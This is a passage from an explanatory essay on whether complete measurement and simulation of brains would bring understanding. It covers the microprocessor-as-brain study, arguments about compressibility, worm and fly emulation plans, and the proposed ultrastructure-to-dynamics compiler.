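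Tolle and colleagues also tried the method on real brains. In one epilepsy patient, with 99 recording channels, the nonlinear model predicted the response to stimulation at a site left out of its training data with a correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. That site was only 3.5 millimetres from the nearest one in the training data. They present the result as a proof of concept because their theorems don't cover untrained sites.

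The proof relies on demanding assumptions. The function f must lose no information, so every hidden variable must be recoverable from the recordings. Three independent sources of activity can't be recovered from two recorded neurons, which rules out the example of A, B and S if all three fluctuate independently. The true dynamics must belong to the family of models under consideration, and the system must visit the whole range of its possible states. The interventions must also override a variable completely at least some of the time, but current from an electrode may only add to the neurons' existing activity. Tolle and colleagues found that their method tolerates some violations of these assumptions in simple simulations.

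Even if all the assumptions are true, the proof applies to the hidden variables, not the synapses. The model of the epilepsy patient used 25 variables to summarise activity from a large part of one hemisphere. Identifying all 25 would help a doctor predict the effect of a pulse of current, but a vast number of different synaptic settings could still produce them.

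## Why complete measurement may not bring understanding

An experimenter who knew every synapse in a brain and could simulate the whole brain might still be unable to explain how it works. An engineer with a trained artificial network is in the same position.

Complete measurement may not bring understanding, either because the usual methods fail to find a short explanation that exists or because no short explanation exists. A microprocessor is a good way to test the methods because its designers already have the explanation.

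### Treating a chip like a brain

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casings of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches. The resulting map was the equivalent of a connectome. Since every transistor follows the same known rule, the map was enough to build a simulation that ran real games.

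Jonas and Kording used three games as the chip's behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play them, so they recorded ten simulated seconds of each game starting up.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers (small stores that hold one byte each). The circuit that adds is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. They wanted to see whether any of their analyses would lead towards this hierarchy.

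They first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense, such as a group that stored information between steps. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so unlike cell types, these were not different kinds of component.

Jonas and Kording then lesioned the transistors one at a time, forcing each permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

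| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Some of the 186 may seem specific to Donkey Kong when they are not. If, among the programs tested, only Donkey Kong's start-up code uses a certain instruction, any transistor needed only to decode that instruction would look like a Donkey Kong transistor, even if thousands of other programs also relied on it.

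To measure tuning, Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightnesses, as a neuron in the visual system might. The researchers knew that the five examples they presented had no direct role in setting the brightness, and thought the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

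The chip's overall activity also looked surprisingly like a brain's. Among 64 transistors, pairs were only weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was very bad at predicting how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in neurons. When Jonas and Kording averaged the switching over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms that differed between regions, but these were by-products of the computation.

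They then used Granger causality, which tests whether one region's past activity improves a prediction of another region's future activity that already uses the second region's own past. It correctly detected the influence of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and in Donkey Kong it falsely indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

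Finally, they used all the transistors at once to look for a few patterns underlying the activity. If X is the table of every transistor's activity over time, the method looks for two smaller tables with no negative entries such that

X ≈ WH

where W gives each transistor's share in each pattern and H gives the strength of each pattern at each moment. They chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but someone who had discovered them would still not know what an instruction is or that the chip can add.

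Many of these results were true. I think the trouble is that each method can only return one kind of answer.

The factorisation, for example, always returns a set of patterns to be added together, so more data would never make it return an adder built from logic gates.

### Is the chip a fair test?

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between chips and brains "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains have backup circuits, vary in how they respond to the same situation and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski also points out that a chip can run any number of programs, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

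Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to understand. It has far fewer parts, all of one type, it behaves the same way every time, and the experimenter can reach everything in it. This is a good answer to the points about variability and backup circuits. If other neurons can take over when one is removed, the lesion may have no visible effect even though that neuron normally contributes, so lesions could be even harder to interpret in a brain.

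It answers the point about software less well. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in the game's memory, not in the processor, so nobody could have found them by lesioning the processor. A brain's learned skills presumably do depend on its own synapses, so a neuron could be specialised for a skill in a way that a transistor can't be specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording concede that studying tuning is arguably more justified in brains, which may be more modular, but they add that close studies of single brain areas have found very varied responses.

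The three games are also poor behaviours for this purpose, because starting any of them uses many of the chip's functions at once. Jonas and Kording agree, and say they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated one mathematical operation at every step. Suppose one program only adds numbers and another only copies them. The transistors that only the first program needs would probably include much of the adder. Neuroscientists can rarely isolate a function like this, because even a simple laboratory task involves attention, perception and movement.

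Better experiments might therefore have succeeded. Jonas and Kording suggest controlling exactly which code the chip runs, developing methods that search for hierarchies, and comparing several processors. They also think theory would have helped, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man. But he and Kording conclude only that neuroscientists would fail "given the approaches they are currently taking". The accusation would be fair if they had claimed that neuroscience could never explain a chip. Their study also doesn't show that complete data are useless, because the simulation they studied could not have existed without the wiring map.

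### How short can an explanation be?

The chip has a short explanation because people designed it with a clear structure. Lillicrap and Kording argue that a brain may have no short explanation. They put this in terms of compressibility, which is how much one can shorten a working description of a system without making the system perform worse.

Tic-tac-toe is highly compressible. It has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody knows a short set of rules that does the same for Go, although people have long tried to explain its strategy in instruction books. Lillicrap and Kording think that the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that however many of the best rules a player learns, the rest still matter a lot.

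The many weaker rules in the tail can together matter more than the best few. Suppose the best rule improves a player's results by one unit, the second by a half, the third by a third, and so on. Out of a million such rules, the best ten supply only about a fifth of the total improvement. If each rule instead helped half as much as the one before, the best ten would supply 99.9 per cent, so a short book of rules would be enough.

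The number of possible games doesn't tell us how long the rules have to be, however. Imagine a pile of 1,001 coins from which two players take turns removing one, two or three, with the last coin winning. There are more than 10^260 possible games, but the player who starts can always win by leaving a multiple of four. So the evidence that Go is hard to compress comes from the failure to find short rules, not from the size of the game. (Lillicrap and Kording's calculation about halving the number of games is a separate matter, because it concerns how many experiments it would take to find an answer.)

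In one sense, perfect Go has a very short description: try every possible continuation to the end, then pick a move that guarantees the best result. A programmer could write this in a few lines, but no computer could finish running it. Lillicrap and Kording exclude this description by asking for a compact way to judge a position instantly. Their claim is therefore about descriptions that are both short and quick to use, and someone may still find one.

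### Balloons and other arbitrary facts

Lillicrap and Kording expect brains to be even less compressible than a program that plays Go, because people have to know about the world. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, often accompany children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. No one could derive these facts from a general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, and knowing only 1,000 bytes about each would take 30 megabytes, about as much text as thirty long novels. Lillicrap and Kording also cite an estimate that knowledge of language alone takes more than a megabyte.

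They conclude that communicating a working model of something like image recognition is presumably hopeless. They are more optimistic where the relevant part of the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

The argument establishes that a complete working model of a knowledgeable brain must be long, but not that an explanation of how the brain uses its knowledge must be. A computer dictionary contains many arbitrary facts, but the program that looks up a word is short, and one can understand it without memorising the dictionary. Lillicrap and Kording similarly separate anatomy and learning rules, which have short descriptions, from everything learned from the world, which needs a long one. It is unclear whether the procedures that an adult brain has learned could also be described briefly. That would be difficult if the same synapses held both the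 facts and the procedures for using them, as may happen in a trained network. Lillicrap and Kording allow that real brains might be easier to understand than artificial networks, for example because they are strongly modular.

Lillicrap and Kording's evidence from artificial networks dates from 2019. Engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand the compressed versions. Researchers were already visualising units, removing them and searching for images that caused errors. Lillicrap and Kording wrote that nobody familiar with this work would say it gave a good understanding of the image classifier AlexNet, the Go program AlphaGo or the language model GPT-2. Researchers have since explained parts of some trained networks, which a later section covers. Lillicrap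 and Kording had allowed for such progress, but they also suggested that someone might prove this kind of understanding impossible, or that a future AI might achieve it even if humans couldn't.

### Why a brain is not like a gas

Physicists can use the pressure, volume and temperature of a litre of air to predict how it responds to compression, without following each of its more than 10^22 molecules. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar intermediate description of the brain, in which a few quantities represent billions of neurons.

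Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy between brains and gases. Molecules of the same gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique, and its connections may carry traces of experience going back to the animal's birth.

This difference doesn't rule out every compact description. In a Hopfield memory network, the connections all differ and depend on what the network has stored, but physicists can calculate that a large network holds about 0.14 random patterns per unit, or roughly 140 patterns for 1,000 units, before its memory breaks down. The calculation is short because its answer is the same whatever the patterns are, but for the same reason we can't use it to find out which patterns a particular network remembers.

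A gas-like theory of the brain could similarly describe its memory capacity or stability, but not what it knows. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such simplified models can be useful, for instance in predicting eye movements. But they deny that a compact model could do what the brain does in domains where the world has no compact description.

### Fitting without rules

Hasson and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how networks learn. They argue that brains and artificial networks both work by "direct fit", adjusting huge numbers of parameters to huge numbers of examples without explicitly modelling the rules that produced those examples. They compare this to natural selection, which fits organisms to their surroundings without any understanding of why a design works.

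The argument depends on the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose that some data points lie on the curve

y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x²

and that all of them have x between 0 and 10. A flexible model with many parameters may predict y very well at x = 5.5 but fail at x = 20, whereas someone who has found the formula can do both. Textbooks warn against such flexible models for this reason. Hasson and colleagues reply that if the examples cover nearly every situation a system will meet, it rarely has to extrapolate.

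Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. It turns the 145,200 numbers that describe a photograph into 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person get similar numbers. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, it could recognise people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues expect that it would do worse on East Asian faces if it were trained only on Western ones, because East Asian faces would lie outside the range of its examples.

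If brains work this way, experiments that vary one or two features at a time could mislead researchers. Hasson and colleagues warn that the simple models from such experiments often describe the experiment's design more than the brain. They also acknowledge that direct fit falls short on some high-level cognition, at least in the networks available when they wrote.

But direct fit is a claim about how a system reaches its solution, and that solution may still follow a simple rule. Gradient descent produced the networks that do modular arithmetic using waves, and researchers could describe how those networks worked. Gradient descent can also miss a simple rule that explains the data. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on tens of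 millions of simulated planetary orbits. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers adapted it to infer the forces, its results implied different laws of gravity for different subsets of the data, even though Newton's single law had generated all of them. Researchers would have to examine each trained system to find out whether it contains a rule.

### Do better predictions cost understanding?

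In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that, in at least one part of neuroscience, models can predict accurately without providing understanding. The argument uses a test from the philosophy of physics, which holds that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations.

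An early model of the motor cortex, which helps control movement, passes this test. Each neuron has a preferred direction of movement, and the model predicts the movement by adding up these directions, weighted by how fast each neuron fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at 30 spikes per second and one that prefers "left" fires at 10, the predicted movement is about 18 degrees to the left of straight down. Anyone can see roughly what would happen if the second neuron fired faster. The model wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are evenly distributed, yet decoders based on it worked surprisingly well.

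Recurrent neural networks later did better at turning brain activity into cursor movements, but their users can't make this kind of rough prediction. Chirimuuta describes the same change in vision research. Simple models predicted how neurons would respond to dots and bars but failed on natural scenes. Convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, predicted the responses to natural scenes much better.

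Chirimuuta doesn't expect better tools to remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the equation a trained network computes, it would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the old models, so it would still be harder to reason about. If the simpler models do provide more understanding, then understanding can't require a literally true description, which Chirimuuta accepts. The argument covers models of what neurons compute, particularly under natural conditions, and not every use of machine learning in neuroscience.

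Crook and Kästner object in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that understanding a model is different from using it to understand the brain. In their example, five factors determine some behaviour. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he uses it perfectly. Alice has a more accurate five-factor model, but she ignores one factor and sometimes makes mistakes with the others. Her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner say that, other things being equal, Alice understands the behaviour better, even though Bob understands his model better.

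The example counts against the claim that a trade-off is inevitable, but Alice's task is easy. Her formula has only a handful of terms and she can mostly work it out in her head, while the user of a trained network starts with millions of weights and no formula. Accurate prediction is also the example's main test of understanding, and whether that test is adequate is the point in dispute. Crook and Kästner have a broader standard, which includes answering many kinds of question about the brain and knowing how to intervene in it. To meet it, they propose working out what a trained network does and then testing the resulting hypotheses on brains. They cite researchers who managed the first step for a network's curve detectors.

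The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Crook and Kästner grant that accurate models may be harder to understand, and say that whether complex models will deepen understanding of the brain is an empirical question. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, adds that a theory that seems unintelligible now may become intelligible as scientists develop new tools and concepts. Thompson also warns against assuming that the true explanation is simple. That warning also applies to Lillicrap and Kording, since a description too long for a textbook could still be correct.

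Recent work suggests that some accurate models were larger than they needed to be. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) built a highly predictive network model of neurons in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain, then looked for much smaller models that would also predict well. They examined how one small model detected dots, which gave them a hypothesis about the real circuit that others can test. They also greatly compressed models of two other visual areas, and concluded that predicting individual neurons doesn't require large networks.

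This weakens Chirimuuta's case, because a model can apparently become much easier to study without losing its predictive power. It weakens Lillicrap and Kording's case less. A small model predicts how one neuron responds to an image, but recognising a balloon takes a great many neurons, and a separate small model for each would still add up to a very long description.

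## Mapping the brain from its parts upward

Reductionist mapping replaces one very ambiguous inverse problem with many smaller measurements and a forward simulation. In the example of neurons A and B, an experimenter can measure the synapse w by stimulating A. With similar measurements for every other connection, the experimenter could calculate the activity of the whole network.

Haspel and colleagues want to find an input-output function for every neuron, like the rule that engineers use for a transistor. For neuron j the rule is

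y_j(t) = f_j(x₁, x₂, … up to time t)

where y_j(t) is the neuron's activity at time t and each x is the recent activity of a cell that influences it. One rule covers thousands of identical transistors, but each neuron may need its own. The rule may also change with the animal's state, and it has to include chemical signals that reach the neuron without passing through a synapse.

### Reverse engineering a worm

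Researchers can recognise each of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* from one worm to the next. Haspel and colleagues therefore propose to stimulate each neuron, record all the others and pool the results from thousands of worms.

Haspel and colleagues would breed worms in which each neuron has a 1 in 150 chance of making a protein that lets light activate it. About 13 per cent of the worms would have no light-sensitive neurons and could serve as controls. Another 72 per cent would have one, two or three (Haspel and colleagues say about 80 per cent), and the rest would have more. Narrow channels of fluid would carry ten paralysed worms at a time under a microscope, which would scan them about ten times a second while flashes of light activated the sensitive neurons. Calcium imaging would record the activity, and coloured labels called NeuroPAL would let software identify each neuron.

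The researchers would then fit a function f_j for every neuron and muscle cell, probably with a neural network, and connect these functions to a simulated body in a simulated environment. The simulated worm should crawl, feed and lay eggs as real worms do. It would not be expected to reproduce learning, which takes longer than the recordings would last.

The real test of the simulation is whether it predicts the effects of perturbations not used to fit it. Boyden and Körding suggest removing an ion channel from the model, removing the same channel from living worms by gene editing, and comparing the results. Haspel and colleagues want a group of perhaps 1,000 slightly different simulated worms to respond to any stimulation as a group of real worms would.

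### How many experiments would it take?

Stimulating every neuron by itself takes 302 kinds of experiment, and stimulating every pair takes another 302 × 301 / 2 = 45,451. (The figure of about 90,000 in Haspel and colleagues' paper counts each pair twice.)

If neurons simply added up their inputs, the pairs would be unnecessary, because the effect of stimulating two neurons would be the sum of their separate effects. But suppose that neuron B fires only when its total input exceeds 10, and that A and C can each supply 6. Stimulating A or C alone does nothing to B, so the single experiments would suggest that neither is connected to it. In the function

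y = ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂

single stimulations can reveal a and b, but only joint stimulation can reveal c.

Studying interactions among three neurons would mean testing 4,545,100 triples. Testing each neuron in a pair at three strengths would increase the number of experiments from 45,451 to 409,059, and varying the timing or the worm's state would multiply that number again.

Nobody needs to run all of these, since most neurons have few inputs. Haspel and colleagues assume about 30 synaptic inputs per neuron. That gives 30 single terms, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, but over a billion terms if every combination matters. They settle on 10,000 parameters per neuron and admit that no one knows the right number. Their estimate of the recording time is

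c² × K × Δt₀ = 3² × 10,000 × 10 seconds = 900,000 seconds

where K is the number of parameters per neuron and Δt₀ is the time needed for a neuron with a single input. The factor c is larger when a neuron's inputs tend to rise and fall together, which makes their effects hard to separate, and random stimulation reduces it. The total is 250 hours (the paper says 250 days by mistake), or 900 worms recorded for 1,000 seconds each. Since the microscope records every neuron at once, the same 250 hours would serve for all of them. With 100,000 parameters per neuron, the top of the range they consider plausible, it would take 2,500 hours.

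However, 900 worms seem too few for the breeding scheme. Both neurons in a given pair would be light-sensitive in only one worm out of 150² = 22,500, so 900 worms would cover about 4 per cent of the pairs. Haspel and colleagues estimate that one automated microscope could process 50,000 worms a year. Each pair would then appear about twice on average, often together with a third neuron, and about 11 per cent of pairs would be missed. A second microscope would reduce this to about 1 per cent. The experiment is large but feasible, provided that interactions among many neurons are rare.

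Some of the data already exist. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce brains in computers, describes how Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs. That is about a quarter of all the pairs in the worm, counting each direction separately. The signals often did not follow the wiring diagram, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside synapses. This is a good reason to stimulate neurons instead of relying on a wiring diagram. But Haspel and colleagues point out that measurements of this kind have so far given only average, linear effects.

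Passive recording looks like a poor substitute for perturbation. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, Haspel and colleagues found that longer recordings improved predictions somewhat, but artificial perturbations improved them greatly. Zanichelli and colleagues also describe forecasting models by Simeon and colleagues, trained on the activity of 284 real worms, that could predict about 20 time steps ahead. Predicting 180 steps ahead would apparently require recording about 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a forecast of activity, not a measurement of how neurons affect each other.

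### Combining different worms

The plan depends on the worms being similar, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that as many as 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. Pooling their data could therefore produce a simulated worm unlike any real one. Suppose a behaviour depends on two synapses in a row and works when their strengths multiply to 0.16. One worm has strengths of 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 0.2 and 0.8. Both behave normally, but a simulation that averages them would have strengths of 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25.

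Haspel and colleagues would deal with this by measuring how much each function varies and drawing many simulated worms from that range. But if they drew the two strengths independently, they would sometimes get 0.8 for both, giving a product of 0.64. They would need to know which values occur together, which they list as an open question. Boyden and Körding want to collect activity, wiring and molecular data from the same animals, which should help. Even so, experiments on a worm with three light-sensitive neurons can reveal only a small part of that worm's circuit.

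Earlier simulations of the worm were based on much less data. The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, had the connectome but direct electrical measurements for only a few types of ion channel, so its members estimated many values from other species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, its simulated worm is capable of basic locomotion. BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has 136 detailed neurons and a body that responds to its surroundings, and it zigzags through a chemical gradient much as a real worm does. However, its builders adjusted the synapses until the simulated activity resembled recordings. This brings back the inverse problem, since quite different synapses might have matched the recordings equally well.

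Haspel and colleagues attribute OpenWorm's difficulties to a lack of data. This is plausible, but only the full experiment could confirm that missing data were the only problem.

### Turning images into parameters

Stimulating every cell to measure its parameters won't work in a human brain. A human cortical neuron has around 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs. At 90 seconds per parameter, the rate in the worm calculation, measuring the pairs for a single neuron would take more than 140 years. Researchers would need to get the parameters without stimulating each cell.

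In March 2026, Kording and colleagues proposed what they call an ultrastructure-to-dynamics compiler. In computing, a compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run. This one would translate detailed images of dead brain tissue into the parameters of a simulation. Its input would be the wiring, the shapes of the neurons, the locations of particular molecules and information about where the tissue came from. Expansion microscopy is one way to get such images. It swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show much finer detail, including labelled molecules.

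The output for each synapse or section of a neuron would be a probability distribution,

p(θ | image, context)

where θ stands for parameters such as the strength and speed of a synapse, how it changes with use and how unreliable it is. If two synapses look the same but one is twice as strong, the compiler should give a wide range for both. Kording and colleagues also require the uncertainty to be calibrated, so that a range with a stated 90 per cent chance of containing the true value does contain it nine times out of ten.

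To build the compiler, experimenters would stimulate living tissue or treat it with drugs, record how its synapses and cells responded, then preserve and image the same tissue. A machine-learning system would learn to predict the responses from the images. This might work because, in certain kinds of synapse, size and cell type already predict a substantial part of the variation in strength, and software can often identify from electron microscope images which chemical a synapse releases.

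Kording and colleagues want to test the compiler at three scales, with benchmarks that researchers agree on before seeing any results.

| Scale | What the model has to predict | What the researchers hold back from training |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | The size, timing and variability of the receiving cell's response | Drugs and changes in chemical release |
| Cell | How fast the neuron fires for a given input, and how it adapts | Some cell types, and drugs that act on ion channels |
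| Circuit | Changes in firing rate and synchrony across many neurons | Interventions such as stimulation with light |

### Cheap images and slow recordings

The proposal relies on the cost of imaging falling much faster than the cost of recording from living brains. Kording and colleagues estimate that expansion microscopy produced about a billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) per dollar in 2015 and about 100 billion in 2024, a doubling time of roughly 16 months, compared with seven years for electrical recordings. Electron microscopy went from about 100 million voxels per dollar in 2018 to a billion in 2025. They present all these figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

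At a billion voxels per dollar, imaging a whole worm at a resolution of 10 nanometres would cost a few thousand dollars. A mouse brain would need about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels, which would cost $500 million at that price and $5 million at 100 billion voxels per dollar. But the cheapest voxels are still far too coarse to trace every connection. The fast expansion method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe resolves details of about 250 nanometres sideways and 750 in depth. These estimates also exclude the cost of preparing the tissue, tracing the neurons and correcting mistakes.

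Kording and colleagues argue that slow physiology need not cancel the compiler's advantage, because the compiler needs recordings as well as images only while it is being trained. Suppose there are 500 kinds of synapse and experimenters measure each kind 100 times under ten conditions. After those 500,000 measurements, the trained compiler could estimate the parameters of billions of synapses from images alone. This works only if the new synapses resemble those in the training data. A compiler trained on one species or brain region may fail on another, and Kording and colleagues don't know how well it would transfer.

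The training data don't exist yet either. No standard collection combines molecular images with recordings of the same tissue under controlled perturbations. Kording and colleagues suggest starting with the retina, where experimenters can control the light input and record the output spikes. They accept that the programme fails if the compiler doesn't work even there.

### State, history and accumulated errors

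Preserved tissue can't show everything that affects how a living brain works. How strongly a neuron responds depends on its recent activity and on neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how whole circuits behave. The number of receptors at a synapse isn't enough to determine its strength, since a receptor may be in the wrong place or switched off by a small chemical change. Kording and colleagues say current labels probably can't detect some of these features, and others may disappear after death.

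To account for neuromodulators, they propose varying the chemicals during training, so that the compiler learns how the parameters shift from one state to another. It could then provide one set of parameters for high dopamine and another for low. This seems reasonable for states that experimenters can control. It doesn't help when past activity changes a synapse's strength without leaving a visible trace, because images of a weak and a strong synapse would then be identical, and no training could teach the compiler to tell them apart. Nobody knows how often this happens.

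Small errors in the parameters might also add up to a large error in the simulation. Random errors are less of a concern because they mostly cancel. If a neuron receives 1,000 equal inputs and each estimate is off by 20 per cent in a random direction, the total is typically off by only 0.6 per cent. Errors in the same direction add up, and circuits with strong feedback magnify them. The pattern of activity described earlier lasts one second because it feeds back on itself with a strength λ of 0.99. Underestimating λ by 1 per cent cuts this to half a second, overestimating it by 1 per cent gives 100 seconds, and overestimating it by 2 per cent makes the activity grow without limit.

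Kording and colleagues note that artificial networks usually keep working when engineers store their weights less precisely, but they don't know whether brains are as tolerant. They expect to have to readjust the simulation using large-scale measurements such as average activity. That would be another inverse problem, but a much smaller one if only a few overall settings needed adjusting.

They list many ways the approach could fail. Preserving and expanding tissue may distort it. Non-neuronal cells and signals that spread through the fluid between cells may matter more than the images show. If the simulation gets something wrong, it may be hard to tell whether a missing measurement or a bad equation caused the error.

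### One fitted number for a fly's brain

The best evidence for mapping so far comes from the fruit fly. The connectome of an adult female's brain contains about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Checking the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years. Researchers have also released a map of a male's entire central nervous system.

Philip Shiu, who is one of the authors of the emulation report, and colleagues turned the female map into a simulation of more than 127,400 neurons. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks back towards its resting voltage, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j is

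W × s_i × n_ij

where n_ij is the number of synapses on the map and s_i is +1 or −1, depending on whether neuron i probably excites or inhibits others. The scale W is the same for the entire brain, and it was the only parameter they fitted. They chose it so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

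Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation got 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. Some tests compared the simulated activity with recordings, while others silenced or activated neurons in real flies to see whether the predicted behaviour followed. In the simulation, one group of taste neurons also appeared to inhibit feeding. Synapse counts, signs and a single overall scale were apparently enough for these questions, despite Bargmann and Marder's warning about wiring diagrams.

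The success is limited to fairly easy cases. The circuits for feeding and grooming are well studied, and it is easier to predict whether a behaviour requires a neuron than exactly when that neuron will fire. The simulated neurons are silent until stimulated, whereas a real brain is always active. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections and nearly all the effects of neuromodulators.

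A connectome can also make stimulation experiments more manageable. The fly has about 20 billion pairs of neurons, counting each direction separately, but only about 0.01 per cent share a synapse. Pospisil and colleagues propose measuring only these roughly two million pairs. They assume that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on one another, but the chemical signals that Randi and colleagues found in the worm make this doubtful.

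### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The MICrONS consortium first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons there, in 14 sessions over six days, and then imaged the same tissue with an electron microscope. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. As of January 2025, people had checked and corrected only about 1,700 of the axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output), or roughly 1.4 per cent.

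MICrONS includes both wiring and activity from the same animal, which is very rare. But Kording and colleagues say that most data sets of this kind lack the molecular detail, electrical measurements or perturbations that a compiler would need. Many inputs to the cubic millimetre of tissue that MICrONS mapped also come from outside it, so anyone simulating it would have to guess them.

Whole-brain recording will not fill this gap in mammals soon. In September 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell resolution. The closest attempts recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. In the mouse, scattered light limits single-cell imaging to the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of the brain. Maps of structure will therefore probably keep growing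 faster than recordings of activity. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that researchers must learn to predict activity from structure, first in small animals where they can check the predictions.

Zanichelli and colleagues also say that researchers have no agreed way to measure success and don't know which biological details a faithful model needs. They reserve "emulation" for a model that produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. Kording and colleagues add that recent high-profile announcements met with justified scepticism because nobody had fixed the tests in advance.

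### The Blue Brain precedent

The Blue Brain Project had already tried to model brain tissue from the bottom up, without a connectome. Its most important recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The modellers placed realistic neurons according to measured densities, tuned their ion channels to match recordings, and put synapses where branches of different neurons came close together. They then removed synapses until the numbers matched experimental data.

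The simulated tissue produced spontaneous activity like a living brain's, and switching off selected neurons gave results similar to those in animals. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the simulation's wiring was realistic only in a statistical sense. The modellers had also tested the simulation against responses to whisker movements, although it was supposed to represent a part of the cortex that doesn't specialise in whiskers. As Zanichelli and colleagues point out, matching some recordings can't show that the mechanism is right when other parameters might have matched them too.

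Kording and colleagues say their proposal reverses Blue Brain's priorities. Blue Brain mostly produced software and models, while the shared measurements that could have determined the models' parameters remained scarce. The compiler project would collect those measurements first and treat the models as replaceable. This would address the main criticism of Blue Brain, but the project is still only a plan.

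Computing power is probably not the main obstacle. Kording and colleagues cite a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. This shows that a computer can run a model that large, but not that the model's parameters are right.

### Would a faithful simulation be an explanation?

Neuroscientists could simulate a brain perfectly and still be unable to explain how it works, just as Jonas and Kording's analyses of the simulated 6502 chip fell short of explaining the chip.

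Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, respond with a different definition of understanding. They argue that evolution has filled brains with useful accidents, so a simple model that a person can read may be very hard to find. In their definition, researchers understand a circuit if they can simulate its activity under many conditions, predict the effects of silencing neurons or cutting connections, and generate artificial connectomes indistinguishable from real ones. Jain and Lichtman accept that a connectome alone isn't enough for this, and they expect AI to help estimate the missing physiological parameters from recordings of the same tissue.

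The definition is testable and suits some purposes well. Kording and colleagues note that drug developers can confirm that a compound reaches its target but can't reliably predict what it will do to a circuit, so many drugs fail late in clinical trials. A simulation that predicted those effects would be valuable even if nobody could summarise how it worked.

It is less convincing as a reply to the objection. The simulated chip fully meets the first two requirements, so by those standards Jonas and Kording understood the 6502 before they began analyzing it. The third requirement is harder to meet, because generating a realistic connectome means capturing regularities that many brains share. But an AI system could learn these regularities and store them in millions of weights, which would give researchers a second network to explain.

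A simulation would still make it easier to look for an explanation. An experimenter could silence each of the 4,545,100 triples of simulated worm neurons in turn, repeat any test from the same starting state, and remove one biological detail at a time to see which predictions get worse. Kording and colleagues expect such tests to show which details matter for which predictions, giving modellers evidence for what to leave out. If most of the details turned out not to matter, the simplified model might be short enough for a person to understand.

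## Studying how brains learn

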